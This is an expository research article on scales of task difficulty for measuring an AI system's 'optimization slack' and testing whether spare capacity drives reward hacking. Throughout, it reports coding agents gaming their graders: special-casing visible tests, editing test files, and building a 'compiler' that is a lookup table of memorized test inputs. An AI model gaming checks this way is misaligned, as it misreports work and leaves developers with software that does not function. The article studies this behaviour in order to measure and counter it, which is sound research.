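# Scales of task difficulty for measuring optimization slack across tasks

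## What optimization slack is and why it needs a scale of difficulty

Optimization slack is the capacity an AI system has beyond what a task demands. It matters for systems trained or selected on an imperfect measure of success. One line of argument holds that such a system needs spare capacity before it can find ways of scoring well without doing the task. To test that argument, researchers have to measure how much slack a system has on a given task, which requires a scale of difficulty that works across very different tasks.

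Suppose a developer gives a bug report to a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself. The developer also supplies tests that the agent can see and run, and accepts the result once they pass. The agent can fix the bug, but it can also write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or edit the test files. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems that left such shortcuts open, and both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated outright. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a milder habit, in which an agent adds a branch to its code only because one visible test uses a particular configuration.

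The same thing happens on large projects. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 complete pieces of software, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, but not the tests that combined those features. An agent building a database, for example, would see separate tests of joining and grouping tables, while a hidden test ran a query that did both. Every agent could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized test inputs. The gap between the two pass rates is an imprecise measure, because honest code whose parts fail to work together also widens it.

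### Goodhart's law and the slack argument

The visible tests are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal of working software. Proxy exploitation, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the measured objective without doing the intended task. The general warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

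- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects on its noise. If a developer keeps the best-scoring of a hundred patches, part of the winner's lead is luck. When goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate that scores *m* above average is on average only *m*/2 better.
- Extremal: strong selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first saw the proxy work. Test results may track quality well among ordinary human patches and badly among the odd programs that a long search turns up.
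- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that leaves the goal behind, like a developer who deletes failing tests.
- Adversarial: an agent with a different objective games the proxy. The lookup-table compiler fits here.

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, how much any of this matters depends on the optimization power directed at the proxy. This power includes both how hard a system searches and how good it is at searching. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric reason. Training can follow the proxy harmlessly until it reaches the edge of the set of achievable policies, where it has to turn. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ enough, the turn lowers the true reward. More optimization pressure makes such a turn more likely.

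A proxy reward can almost always be exploited. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions) raises one and lowers the other. Their example is a robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. The definition is strict, since a single such pair of policies is enough, but it shifts the question from whether a flaw exists to whether a particular system will reach it. Pan and colleagues (2022) had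 already seen the true reward collapse suddenly as optimization of a proxy continued.

Fixing the bug takes some capacity, and looking for another way to pass the tests and making it work takes more. If the slack argument is right, a system with barely enough capacity for the fix has none left for exploiting the proxy, so it should behave as intended even when the tests are poor. A system with plenty of spare capacity should be the one that cheats.

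Its closest formal relative comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent chooses policies so as to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from a safe starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the agent has moved from its start and λ is the optimization pressure. Under their conditions, an agent that maximizes the proxy without limit ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about the true reward. Yet for any information budget, however small, there is some proxy and some positive λ at which the agent does better than the starting policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It supports the intuition that a limited optimizer can be useful and safe with a flawed objective. It does not establish the slack argument, because nothing in the formula stands for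 the difficulty of the task, and the theorem gives no recipe for finding the right λ.

In its plain form, the argument also assumes that cheating is harder than honest work, when it is often easier. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made tasks harder while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. By this argument, harder tasks leave less slack, so exploitation should have fallen. It didn't fall in any of the 13 models, and it rose across them as a group. Exploits also vary in difficulty. In one experiment, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) leaked the answer to a model in training, either directly or behind one to three steps of arithmetic. The model learned to exploit the leak in every version, but took longer when there were more steps.

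So two quantities need separate names. Write *C* for the capacity of the system, *D*<sub>task</sub> for the difficulty of solving the task as intended, and *D*<sub>exploit</sub> for the difficulty of finding and using a flaw in the measured objective:

task slack = *C* − *D*<sub>task</sub>

exploit slack = *C* − *D*<sub>exploit</sub>

*C* cancels when one slack is subtracted from the other, so how much easier it is to cheat than to do the work depends only on the task, and extra capacity raises both slacks by the same amount. If the exploit is harder than the task, a system in the window *D*<sub>task</sub> ≤ *C* < *D*<sub>exploit</sub> can do the work but cannot yet cheat. The slack argument is a claim about that window. If the exploit is easier, no such window exists, and a system between the two levels can only cheat. This assumes that a single number *C* describes capacity for both activities,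 but a model might be much better at reading test files than at writing compilers.

### A working definition

"Optimization slack" has no standard definition in the literature. In related work, Carlsmith's *On "slack" in training* uses "slack" differently, to mean how far a training process tolerates behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward, and says he has no good way to make the idea much more precise. The working definition of optimization slack here is capacity minus difficulty on a logarithmic scale, or capacity divided by difficulty on a raw one. These agree because the logarithm of a ratio is the difference of the logarithms. If a system can manage tasks of up to four hours and a given task takes fifteen minutes, the raw slack is 16 and the logarithmic slack is four doublings.

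Measuring slack on a task requires knowing more than the system's capacity. A benchmark score seems to report capacity, but it depends on the questions as much as on the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. That score barely helps predict whether the model will solve a particular problem from the same competition, let alone one from another source. The model can have a lot of slack on one problem and fall short on the next.

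Capacity may also not be a single quantity. Zhou and colleagues rate questions on 18 separate demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and rate models on matching abilities. In a small example, they compare a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) to a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which add up to a surplus of 4, but the system should still fail because its second ability is two levels below what the task requires. Any single number for slack hides shortfalls like this, and the risk of missing one grows as the tasks being compared become less alike.

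### What kinds of scale permit

Numbers allow more arithmetic than the things they stand for. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing any information. The types that matter for slack are these:

| Scale | Everyday example | Harmless changes | Meaningful statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any that keep the order | This mineral is harder than that one |
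| Interval | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Monday to Friday is twice as long as Monday to Wednesday |
| Ratio | Length, duration, kelvins | Multiply by a positive constant | This plank is twice as long as that one |

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but a step from 3 to 4 need not equal a step from 9 to 10. Interval scales have equal steps but don't support ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, which are not in a ratio of two to one. In kelvins, which start from a true zero, the hotter object is about 10% hotter. Statisticians have disputed Stevens's typology of measurement scales for decades, as Velleman and Wilkinson point out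 in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, and Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data, which his typology forbids, often leads to useful results. The typology is still a good guide to which claims about slack are meaningful.

Ranking is enough to tell which case has more slack when either the system or the task stays fixed. A system has more slack on the easier of two tasks, and the more able of two systems has more slack on the same task. When both the system and the task change, ranking is no longer enough, because we are comparing two gaps between ability and difficulty and need to know how large the steps on the scale are. Most comparisons across domains are of this kind.

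Saying that one system has twice the slack of another requires a measure of slack with a true zero. If slack is capacity minus difficulty, an interval scale is enough. Neither capacity nor difficulty has a true zero on such a scale, but the difference between them does, because it is zero when they are equal. Similarly, one duration can be twice another even though calendar dates have no true zero. If slack is capacity divided by difficulty, the raw scale must have a true zero of its own, because moving the zero changes every ratio. Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales for the same reason. The meaning of "twice" also depends on whether slack is the raw ratio or its logarithm. A system whose capacity is 16 times the difficulty has four times the raw slack of a system whose capacity is 4 times the difficulty, but only twice the logarithmic slack (four doublings against two).

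### Four tests for a scale of difficulty

Capacity and difficulty must share a unit so that one can be subtracted from the other. Lines of code may describe the size of a task, but they don't directly measure a model's capacity. Researchers have to define that capacity, usually as the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues derive their ability levels this way.

A step of a given size must mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. Benchmark percentages don't meet this requirement, because a gain from 50% to 55% can represent a very different amount of progress than a gain from 94% to 99%. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) meets it by construction, measuring difficulty in bits of search effort so that each extra bit doubles the computation an idealized search would need. Only an experiment can show whether each extra bit also makes an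 equal difference to a real language model.

A unit of difficulty must mean the same thing in every domain. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes current AI evaluation as a set of "largely incommensurable practices", and psychology has long had the same problem. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the example of two scales for people, one that counts the numbers a person can remember and one that grades levels of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Each scale may be sound by itself, but there is no way to convert units of one into units of the other. As a rough check for slack, a system with two units to spare on a coding task and two on a mathematics problem should succeed about equally often on both.

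The resulting slack must also predict behaviour on tasks that weren't used to build the scale. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because tasks are rated hard when models fail them and the same failures are then used to confirm the rating. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of check with 15 language models, and their demand ratings predicted success on new tasks and new benchmarks better than methods that learned from the text of the questions. But the slack argument also needs slack to predict proxy exploitation, and a scale that predicts success well could still predict exploitation badly.

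### The four candidates

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models, long used for school and intelligence tests, that estimates solvers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from a table of successes and failures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, placing them and models on one numerical scale. Human time is how long a person with relevant expertise takes to complete the task. The base-model solve rate is the share of a model's independent attempts that succeed before the training or search under study begins. Solution length is the number of lines of code, tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or actions in a solution. Its theoretical precursor is Levin complexity, the smallest sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time among all programs that produce the answer.

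The candidate scales have different requirements for assigning a task a difficulty. IRT and the solve rate both need a record of attempts, and Hernández-Orallo notes that difficulty measured on a population of solvers cannot place a task that nobody has solved yet. Human time needs a person who can finish the task and somebody to pay for the hours. Solution length needs one worked solution, which the task's author often already has.

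## Difficulty estimated from which models succeed: item response theory

Item response theory uses a table of successes and failures, with a row for each solver and a column for each task. For AI systems, the solver is usually an agent, which is a language model together with its scaffold. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and instructions and carries out its actions.

### The Rasch model

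The simplest version is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

*P* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Rearranging gives

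log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = θ − *b*

The left side is the agent's log-odds of success and the right side is capacity minus difficulty, so slack under the Rasch model equals those log-odds, measured in logits. A slack of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance of success. A slack of 0 means a 50% chance, and a slack of −2 means 12%.

Suppose two agents attempt two tasks many times, with these success rates (log-odds in brackets):

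| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 88% (2) | 50% (0) |
| Agent B | 50% (0) | 12% (−2) |

Agent A is 2 logits ahead of agent B on both tasks, and task 2 is 2 logits harder than task 1 for both agents. Abilities of 1 and −1 and difficulties of −1 and 1 reproduce all four cells. Adding 100 to all four values gives the same result, because only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter. Researchers therefore usually fix the zero point by setting the average ability to zero. If agent B had never tried task 2, the other three cells would still imply a 12% success rate for it on that task, which is how the method compares agents that attempted different tasks. The model would be wrong if agent A led by 2 logits on one task and by nothing on the other, because no choice of abilities and difficulties would fit.

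In practice, most agents try a task only once or a few times, which is too few to estimate the log-odds from a single cell of the table. We therefore fit all the abilities and difficulties jointly, by finding the values that make the whole table most probable. These values maximize the sum of *y* log *P* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *P*) over all recorded attempts, where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

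*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a model to the results of 11 agents that had to find and repair security flaws in real software. Each agent made four attempts at each of 250 tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the rest, which correspond to slacks of about 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3 logits. The difficulty of 66 tasks exceeded the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent had negative slack on about a quarter of the benchmark. Refitting the model to resampled data gave counts from 48 to 78. Because every agent attempted every task equally often, the fitted abilities rank the agents exactly as their average success rates do, but the model also places the tasks on the same scale as the agents.

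### When discrimination varies

On some tasks a small gain in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success, and on others it barely matters. The two-parameter model gives each task a discrimination *a* to allow for this:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

When items differ in discrimination (*a*), the same slack gives different chances of success. A slack of 2 gives an 88% chance with *a* = 1 but only 73% with *a* = 0.5. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports one item with a discrimination of about 2.45, for which a slack of 2 would give more than 99%.

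The best-known AI scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, which applies the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It treats a whole benchmark as one item and combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, by using models that have taken several benchmarks to link one benchmark to the next. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same fitted difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes:

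| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The model at 150 has 4.6 points of slack on both benchmarks and does much better on ARC-AGI. The model at 140 does better on WeirdML. Which benchmark is harder in practice therefore depends on the model. This can't happen under the Rasch model, where the order of task difficulty is the same for every agent.

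Multiplying slack by *a* restores the link to the odds, but it makes honest work and cheating harder to compare because capacity no longer cancels. The difference between *a*<sub>task</sub>(θ − *b*<sub>task</sub>) and *a*<sub>exploit</sub>(θ − *b*<sub>exploit</sub>) changes with θ unless the two discriminations are equal, so a more capable agent might gain margin on the exploit faster than on the task, or the other way round.

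The two-parameter model also has an arbitrary unit. Doubling every θ and *b* and halving every *a* leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the zero by making the difficulties sum to zero, and the unit by making the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. It then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Another project, BRIDGE, ties fitted difficulty to how long tasks take humans.

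Epoch's index can't measure slack on individual tasks. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark might solve every task half the time, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest. Its slack on each task would be zero in the first case and large, either positive or negative, in the second.

The choice between one and two parameters makes little difference to how models rank. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, fitted both versions to 923,158 evaluation records they assembled from 30 benchmarks. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.99, and the one-parameter (Rasch) ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's index. Slack depends on distances between agents and tasks, though, and two scales can rank the models the same way but disagree about those distances.

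### Fitting a sparse table

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) applies item response theory to an earlier version of the *Messier* data. Its main analysis covers 5,230 tasks from 17 agentic benchmarks, in areas such as programming, mathematics, web navigation and office work. The 497 agents, built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds, made an average of 1.2 attempts at each task they tried. The 415,470 recorded outcomes cover fewer than one in six of the possible pairs of agent and task.

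Gaps like these make the plain joint fit unreliable. The fit depends only on θ − *b*, so if an agent has few results and its ability is estimated too high, the estimated difficulties of the tasks it failed can rise to compensate. Krsteski and Meyer therefore start by assuming that abilities and difficulties cluster around zero, and estimate a range of plausible values for each. A task with little data then stays near the middle of the scale until there is evidence to move it.

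Their fit scores 0.937 on a common measure called AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. It sounds like strong evidence that the difficulties are right, but Krsteski and Meyer show how little a high AUC can mean. If agent *i* succeeded on task *s* and agent *j* failed on task *t*, then

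AUC = probability that θ<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*s*</sub> > θ<sub>*j*</sub> − *b*<sub>*t*</sub>

Now give every task the same difficulty. The two *b*'s cancel, and what remains is the probability that the agent that succeeded is more able than the agent that failed. Able agents account for more of the successes and weak agents for more of the failures, so this is well above one half even though the difficulties contain no information at all. They tried several such assignments:

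| Difficulty given to each task | AUC | Task pairs within a benchmark in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Its fitted value | 0.937 | 100% |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% (all tied) |
| The same value for every task | 0.715 | 0% (all tied) |
| Fitted values shuffled among tasks | 0.610 | 50% |

The difference in an agent's slack between two tasks comes entirely from the difference in their difficulty *b*, which AUC can miss. Anyone who uses fitted difficulties to measure slack should check how well those difficulties order the tasks.

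The 0.937 also comes from the outcomes used to fit the model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agent Psychometrics*, hiding some outcomes on coding benchmarks and predicting them from the rest. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult bug fixes and other software tasks, the AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.919 when the fit included those outcomes. On GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster, it was 0.814 compared with 0.920. The model predicts new outcomes, but less well than its fit suggests, especially on a small benchmark like GSO.

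Krsteski and Meyer also tried to predict a task's difficulty from its description, before any agent had attempted it, using features such as how uncertain a small language model was when reading a reasoning trace about the task. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with fitted difficulty when the predictor was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 on a benchmark new to the predictor. The predictions might help a designer sort candidate tasks, but they are too inaccurate to measure slack on any one task.

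### Separating the model from its scaffold

The ability θ belongs to the agent, so it changes when the same model gets a different scaffold. Ge and colleagues split it into two parts:

*P* = σ(θ<sub>model</sub> + θ<sub>scaffold</sub> − *b*)

Public leaderboards rarely include the same agents, but their agents often share models or scaffolds, which makes it possible to cover four coding benchmarks with a single fit. The average difficulty was −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes in Python projects), 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO, which matches the intended order of difficulty.

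On this scale, improving the scaffold (the software around a model) adds slack without changing the model. The fitted value is −0.71 for SWE-agent and 0.55 for OpenHands CodeAct 2.1. Moving a model from the first scaffold to the second adds about 1.25 logits on every task, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 78%. Anyone who compared slack between models without holding the scaffold fixed could easily mistake a difference of this size for a difference between the models.

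The decomposition predicts well for combinations of model and scaffold that were absent from the fit. On SWE-bench Verified, it reached an AUC of 0.930 for these combinations, compared with 0.852 from predicting each task's average success rate. Ge and colleagues also estimated model abilities from runs that all used one scaffold, and these had a correlation of 0.974 with the abilities from the full decomposition. But the models in that comparison had run with only about three scaffolds on average, so it was an easy test of the decomposition.

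The evidence that the two parts are additive is weaker. Adding them gave an AUC of 0.939 on hidden outcomes, but taking only the larger or only the smaller gave 0.937. Forty-six of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once in the data, so a scaffold tested with a strong model could get credit that belongs to the model. Ge and colleagues also warn that the two parts may not stay independent as developers train models together with specialized scaffolds. Removing such a model from the scaffold it trained with might then lower its performance by much more than the fitted amount.

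### What else gets into the difficulty

If every agent fails a task, raising *b* always makes the table more probable, so the plain estimate is infinite. If every agent succeeds, the estimate is negative infinity. In *CWE-bench*, 20 of the 250 tasks were not solved by any agent. Ge and colleagues dropped unsolved tasks when they compared difficulties across benchmarks. Epoch AI replaces scores of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Krsteski and Meyer's starting assumption keeps the estimates finite, but it also largely determines their values for such tasks.

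The tasks that every agent solves are the more serious loss for the slack argument. Agents have the most capacity to spare on these tasks, and the slack argument implies that they should cheat most there, but the table shows only that slack is large, not how large. An agent that is barely reliable on a task and one that could do something ten times harder would both have a perfect record.

The estimates also depend on which agents are in the table. If researchers centre the scale on average ability, adding many weak agents moves the zero, but this is harmless because every θ and *b* shifts by the same amount. In principle, the Rasch model also makes the gap between two tasks the same for any pool of agents, but only if agents differ in a single ability. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5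 never did. Some of that is luck, since each model had only four attempts at each task, but a pool of agents similar to Claude Opus 5.5 would probably produce a different order of difficulty from a pool similar to GPT-6 Astra.

Those two agents also differ in consistency. Over four attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results (at least one pass and one failure) on 44 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 66, although their average success rates were within three points. Under the Rasch model, two agents of nearly equal ability should have about the same number of mixed results, so discrimination may vary between agents as well as between tasks. The evaluation group METR already allows for this by fitting a separate slope for each model when it relates success to human time, as noted in a discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

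A missing instruction or a faulty test can raise *b* just as a hard problem does. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two SWE-bench Verified tasks from an OpenAI audit. One lacked information that the agent needed. Agents solved it in only 9% of attempts, and its fitted difficulty was 2.58, among the hardest tenth of the benchmark. The other showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the solution in training. Agents solved it in 72% of attempts, and its fitted difficulty was −2.35. As one would expect, the fitted difficulty was higher than the value predicted from the task's description for the first task and lower for the second. Two examples don't show that this gap reliably detects faulty tasks, but flaws are common among tasks that models often fail. The audit found material flaws in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of the 138 frequently failed tasks it examined.

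Estimated difficulty also depends on how strict the grader is. On a benchmark of legal work in the *Messier* data, agents passed 0.17% of attempts when they had to satisfy every check and 30% when half the checks were enough. That is a shift of about 5.5 in log-odds. The figure is rough because it pools tasks and agents, but it is larger than the gap between the average difficulties of SWE-bench Verified and GSO. *CWE-bench* counts an attempt as a failure when a safety filter blocks the request, so its difficulty estimates can partly reflect refusals to work on security problems.

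Cheating creates a worse problem for a test of the slack argument, because the table records only whether an agent passed the grader, not how. Passes gained by exploiting the tests count as successes and lower *b*, so a task that is easy to cheat on looks easy, and every agent seems to have plenty of slack on it. A researcher who compared slack with cheating would find a correlation that came partly from the scoring. An impossible task with weak tests produces the opposite error. Its *b* is high because honest agents always fail, so the few agents that pass by cheating appear to have little slack. To measure task slack, researchers would have to identify the cheating attempts and count them as failures before fitting the model.

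### The curve that sets the intervals

Even a complete table with perfect grading contains only successes and failures. The researcher chooses the logistic curve that converts success rates into distances on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, but this equivalence depends on the choice of curve.

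Other curves convert success rates into units differently. On the logistic curve, the steps from 12% to 50% and from 50% to 88% are both 2 units. The curve *P* = exp(−e<sup>−*z*</sup>) is also S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1, but it is not symmetrical. It makes the same two steps about 1.1 and 1.7 units, so the upper step is about 50% larger. An agent that was equally far above one task and below another on the logistic curve would be further from one of them on this curve, even though its success rates had not changed.

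With enough attempts, researchers might be able to show that one curve fits better than another, as long as all tasks share the same shape of curve apart from shifting and stretching. That is a strong assumption for tasks as different as a multiple-choice question and a week of programming. Without it, the data can't determine how far apart agents are in ability. Researchers could apply any increasing function to every ability and redraw each task's curve to compensate, which would leave every prediction the same but could make the gaps between agents almost any size. Mokken scaling assumes only that abler solvers do better and that all solvers find the same tasks harder, so it produces rankings without distances, which are not enough for comparing slack across domains.

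The assumption that all the curves have the same basic shape also affects measured progress. Benchmark designers naturally write new tasks that separate the best current models. If models improve at a steady rate but newer benchmarks have steeper curves, scores will rise faster. The fit can separate the models' contribution to that rise from the benchmarks' only because of this assumption.

A good argument for the Rasch model is that one logit has a definite meaning if every task has the same discrimination. A one-logit advantage then multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task. Task difficulty cancels when we compare two agents, and agent ability cancels when we compare two tasks. Chess ratings are similar, since a lead of 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds by the same factor whether both players are beginners or grandmasters. Researchers can test the claim by checking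 whether the gap between two agents, in log-odds, stays the same across groups of tasks.

Real tasks differ in discrimination, so researchers can keep the property only by dropping the tasks that don't fit the model. The remaining tasks may no longer represent the work they wanted to measure. An agent's slack on the dropped tasks, which might include the ones with exploitable tests, then could not be measured on the scale.

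Even a perfect Rasch scale measures the odds of passing these particular tasks, which may not be proportional to spare capacity more broadly. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% on a bug fix gains 2.3 logits of slack, as much as one that improves from 50% to 91%. The first agent may only have stopped making rare slips, which would make it little better at finding a flaw in the tests.

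## Difficulty measured by how long human experts take

Human time measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, rather than by how AI systems perform. METR used it to build the best-known measure of AI capability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster on a graphics processor, takes eight hours.

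### How METR times a task

METR hires professionals, whom it calls baseliners, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back into hours. If three people take one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary mean is 3 hours 20 minutes. METR researcher David Rein said in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR uses the geometric mean because some people take much longer than others and it did not want a slow attempt to dominate the result.

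AI agents then attempt every task several times. Where a task gives partial scores, researchers turn them into passes and failures using a threshold that represents human performance. They then fit a curve for each agent:

log-odds of success = β × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes humans, and *h* and β are the agent's fitted parameters. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the two-parameter model of item response theory, but METR gets the difficulty, log *t*, from human times instead of estimating it from the agents' results.

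A time horizon measures task length by how long human experts take, not by how long an agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Slack in doublings

With capacity and difficulty both in hours, slack in doublings is:

slack = log<sub>2</sub>(*h* / *t*)

An agent with a 4-hour horizon has two doublings of slack on a 1-hour task, none on a 4-hour task and minus two on a 16-hour task.

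The slope β is the increase in the log-odds of success for each doubling of slack. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, and a factor of four to six is 2 to 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of slack adds about 0.5 to 0.7 logits. Two doublings of slack therefore give a 75% to 80% chance of success. Researchers also have to use one level of reliability throughout, because measuring capacity by the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon would reduce the slack on every task by at least two doublings.

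These figures are averages over many tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' success rates, but individual tasks can fall far from the curve. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, its slack is within about 0.6 doublings of zero, and a typical slope would give it a 45% to 60% chance of success on each. But it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with no slack according to human time could therefore be much more capable than a particular task requires.

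### A unit from outside AI

The time a person needs for a task doesn't depend on which models exist, so it can separate tasks that every agent solves, which item response theory can't do. If a person needs one minute for one such task and one hour for another, an agent with a 4-hour horizon has about eight doublings of slack on the first and two on the second.

A task's human time doesn't depend on which agents are tested or whether they cheat. Cheating can still inflate an agent's time horizon, because the horizon depends on which tasks the agent passes. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore the suspicious runs.

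Researchers could use the same procedure to put exploits on the scale, by timing people as they try to pass a task's tests without doing the work. If the honest solution takes eight hours and special-casing the tests takes one, the exploit is three doublings easier, and every agent has three doublings more exploit slack than task slack. This gap would be estimated from human times, and models might find exploits relatively easier or harder than people do.

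Duration also has a true zero, so the ratio *h*/*t* is meaningful. But that zero is a property of duration rather than difficulty, and difficulties don't add as durations do. Two 1-hour tasks done in succession take 2 hours, but they don't make a 2-hour task of the kind METR wants to measure. METR counts a thousand 1-hour mathematics problems as a 1-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous attempts.

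METR expected long tasks to be hard for AI because agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step, according to its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). If every step carried the same risk of failure, agents would fail longer tasks more often because those tasks have more steps. Rein describes human time as a rough proxy for the number of actions a task requires, deliberately leaving out the need for expertise.

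Measuring difficulty by human time ignores how many people have the expertise a task requires. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, compared multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a couple of minutes for people who know how, so the two tasks are rated equally difficult, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that many benchmarks already measure how few people can answer a question, and that models do very well on those while failing at ordinary errands. That is a good reason to measure length separately. But when difficulty is measured by time alone, an agent without the necessary knowledge can appear to have plenty of slack on a short, specialized task.

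### Errors in the human times

METR doesn't have a measured time for every task. In the original suite, researchers estimated the times of 21 tasks themselves. Rein thought that one of these was a task to find two inputs that give the same code under a modified version of MD5, an old method of condensing a file into a short code. The seven tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, all count as eight hours, and an agent passes by matching the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks have guessed times more often than shorter ones do. These long tasks matter most for current models.

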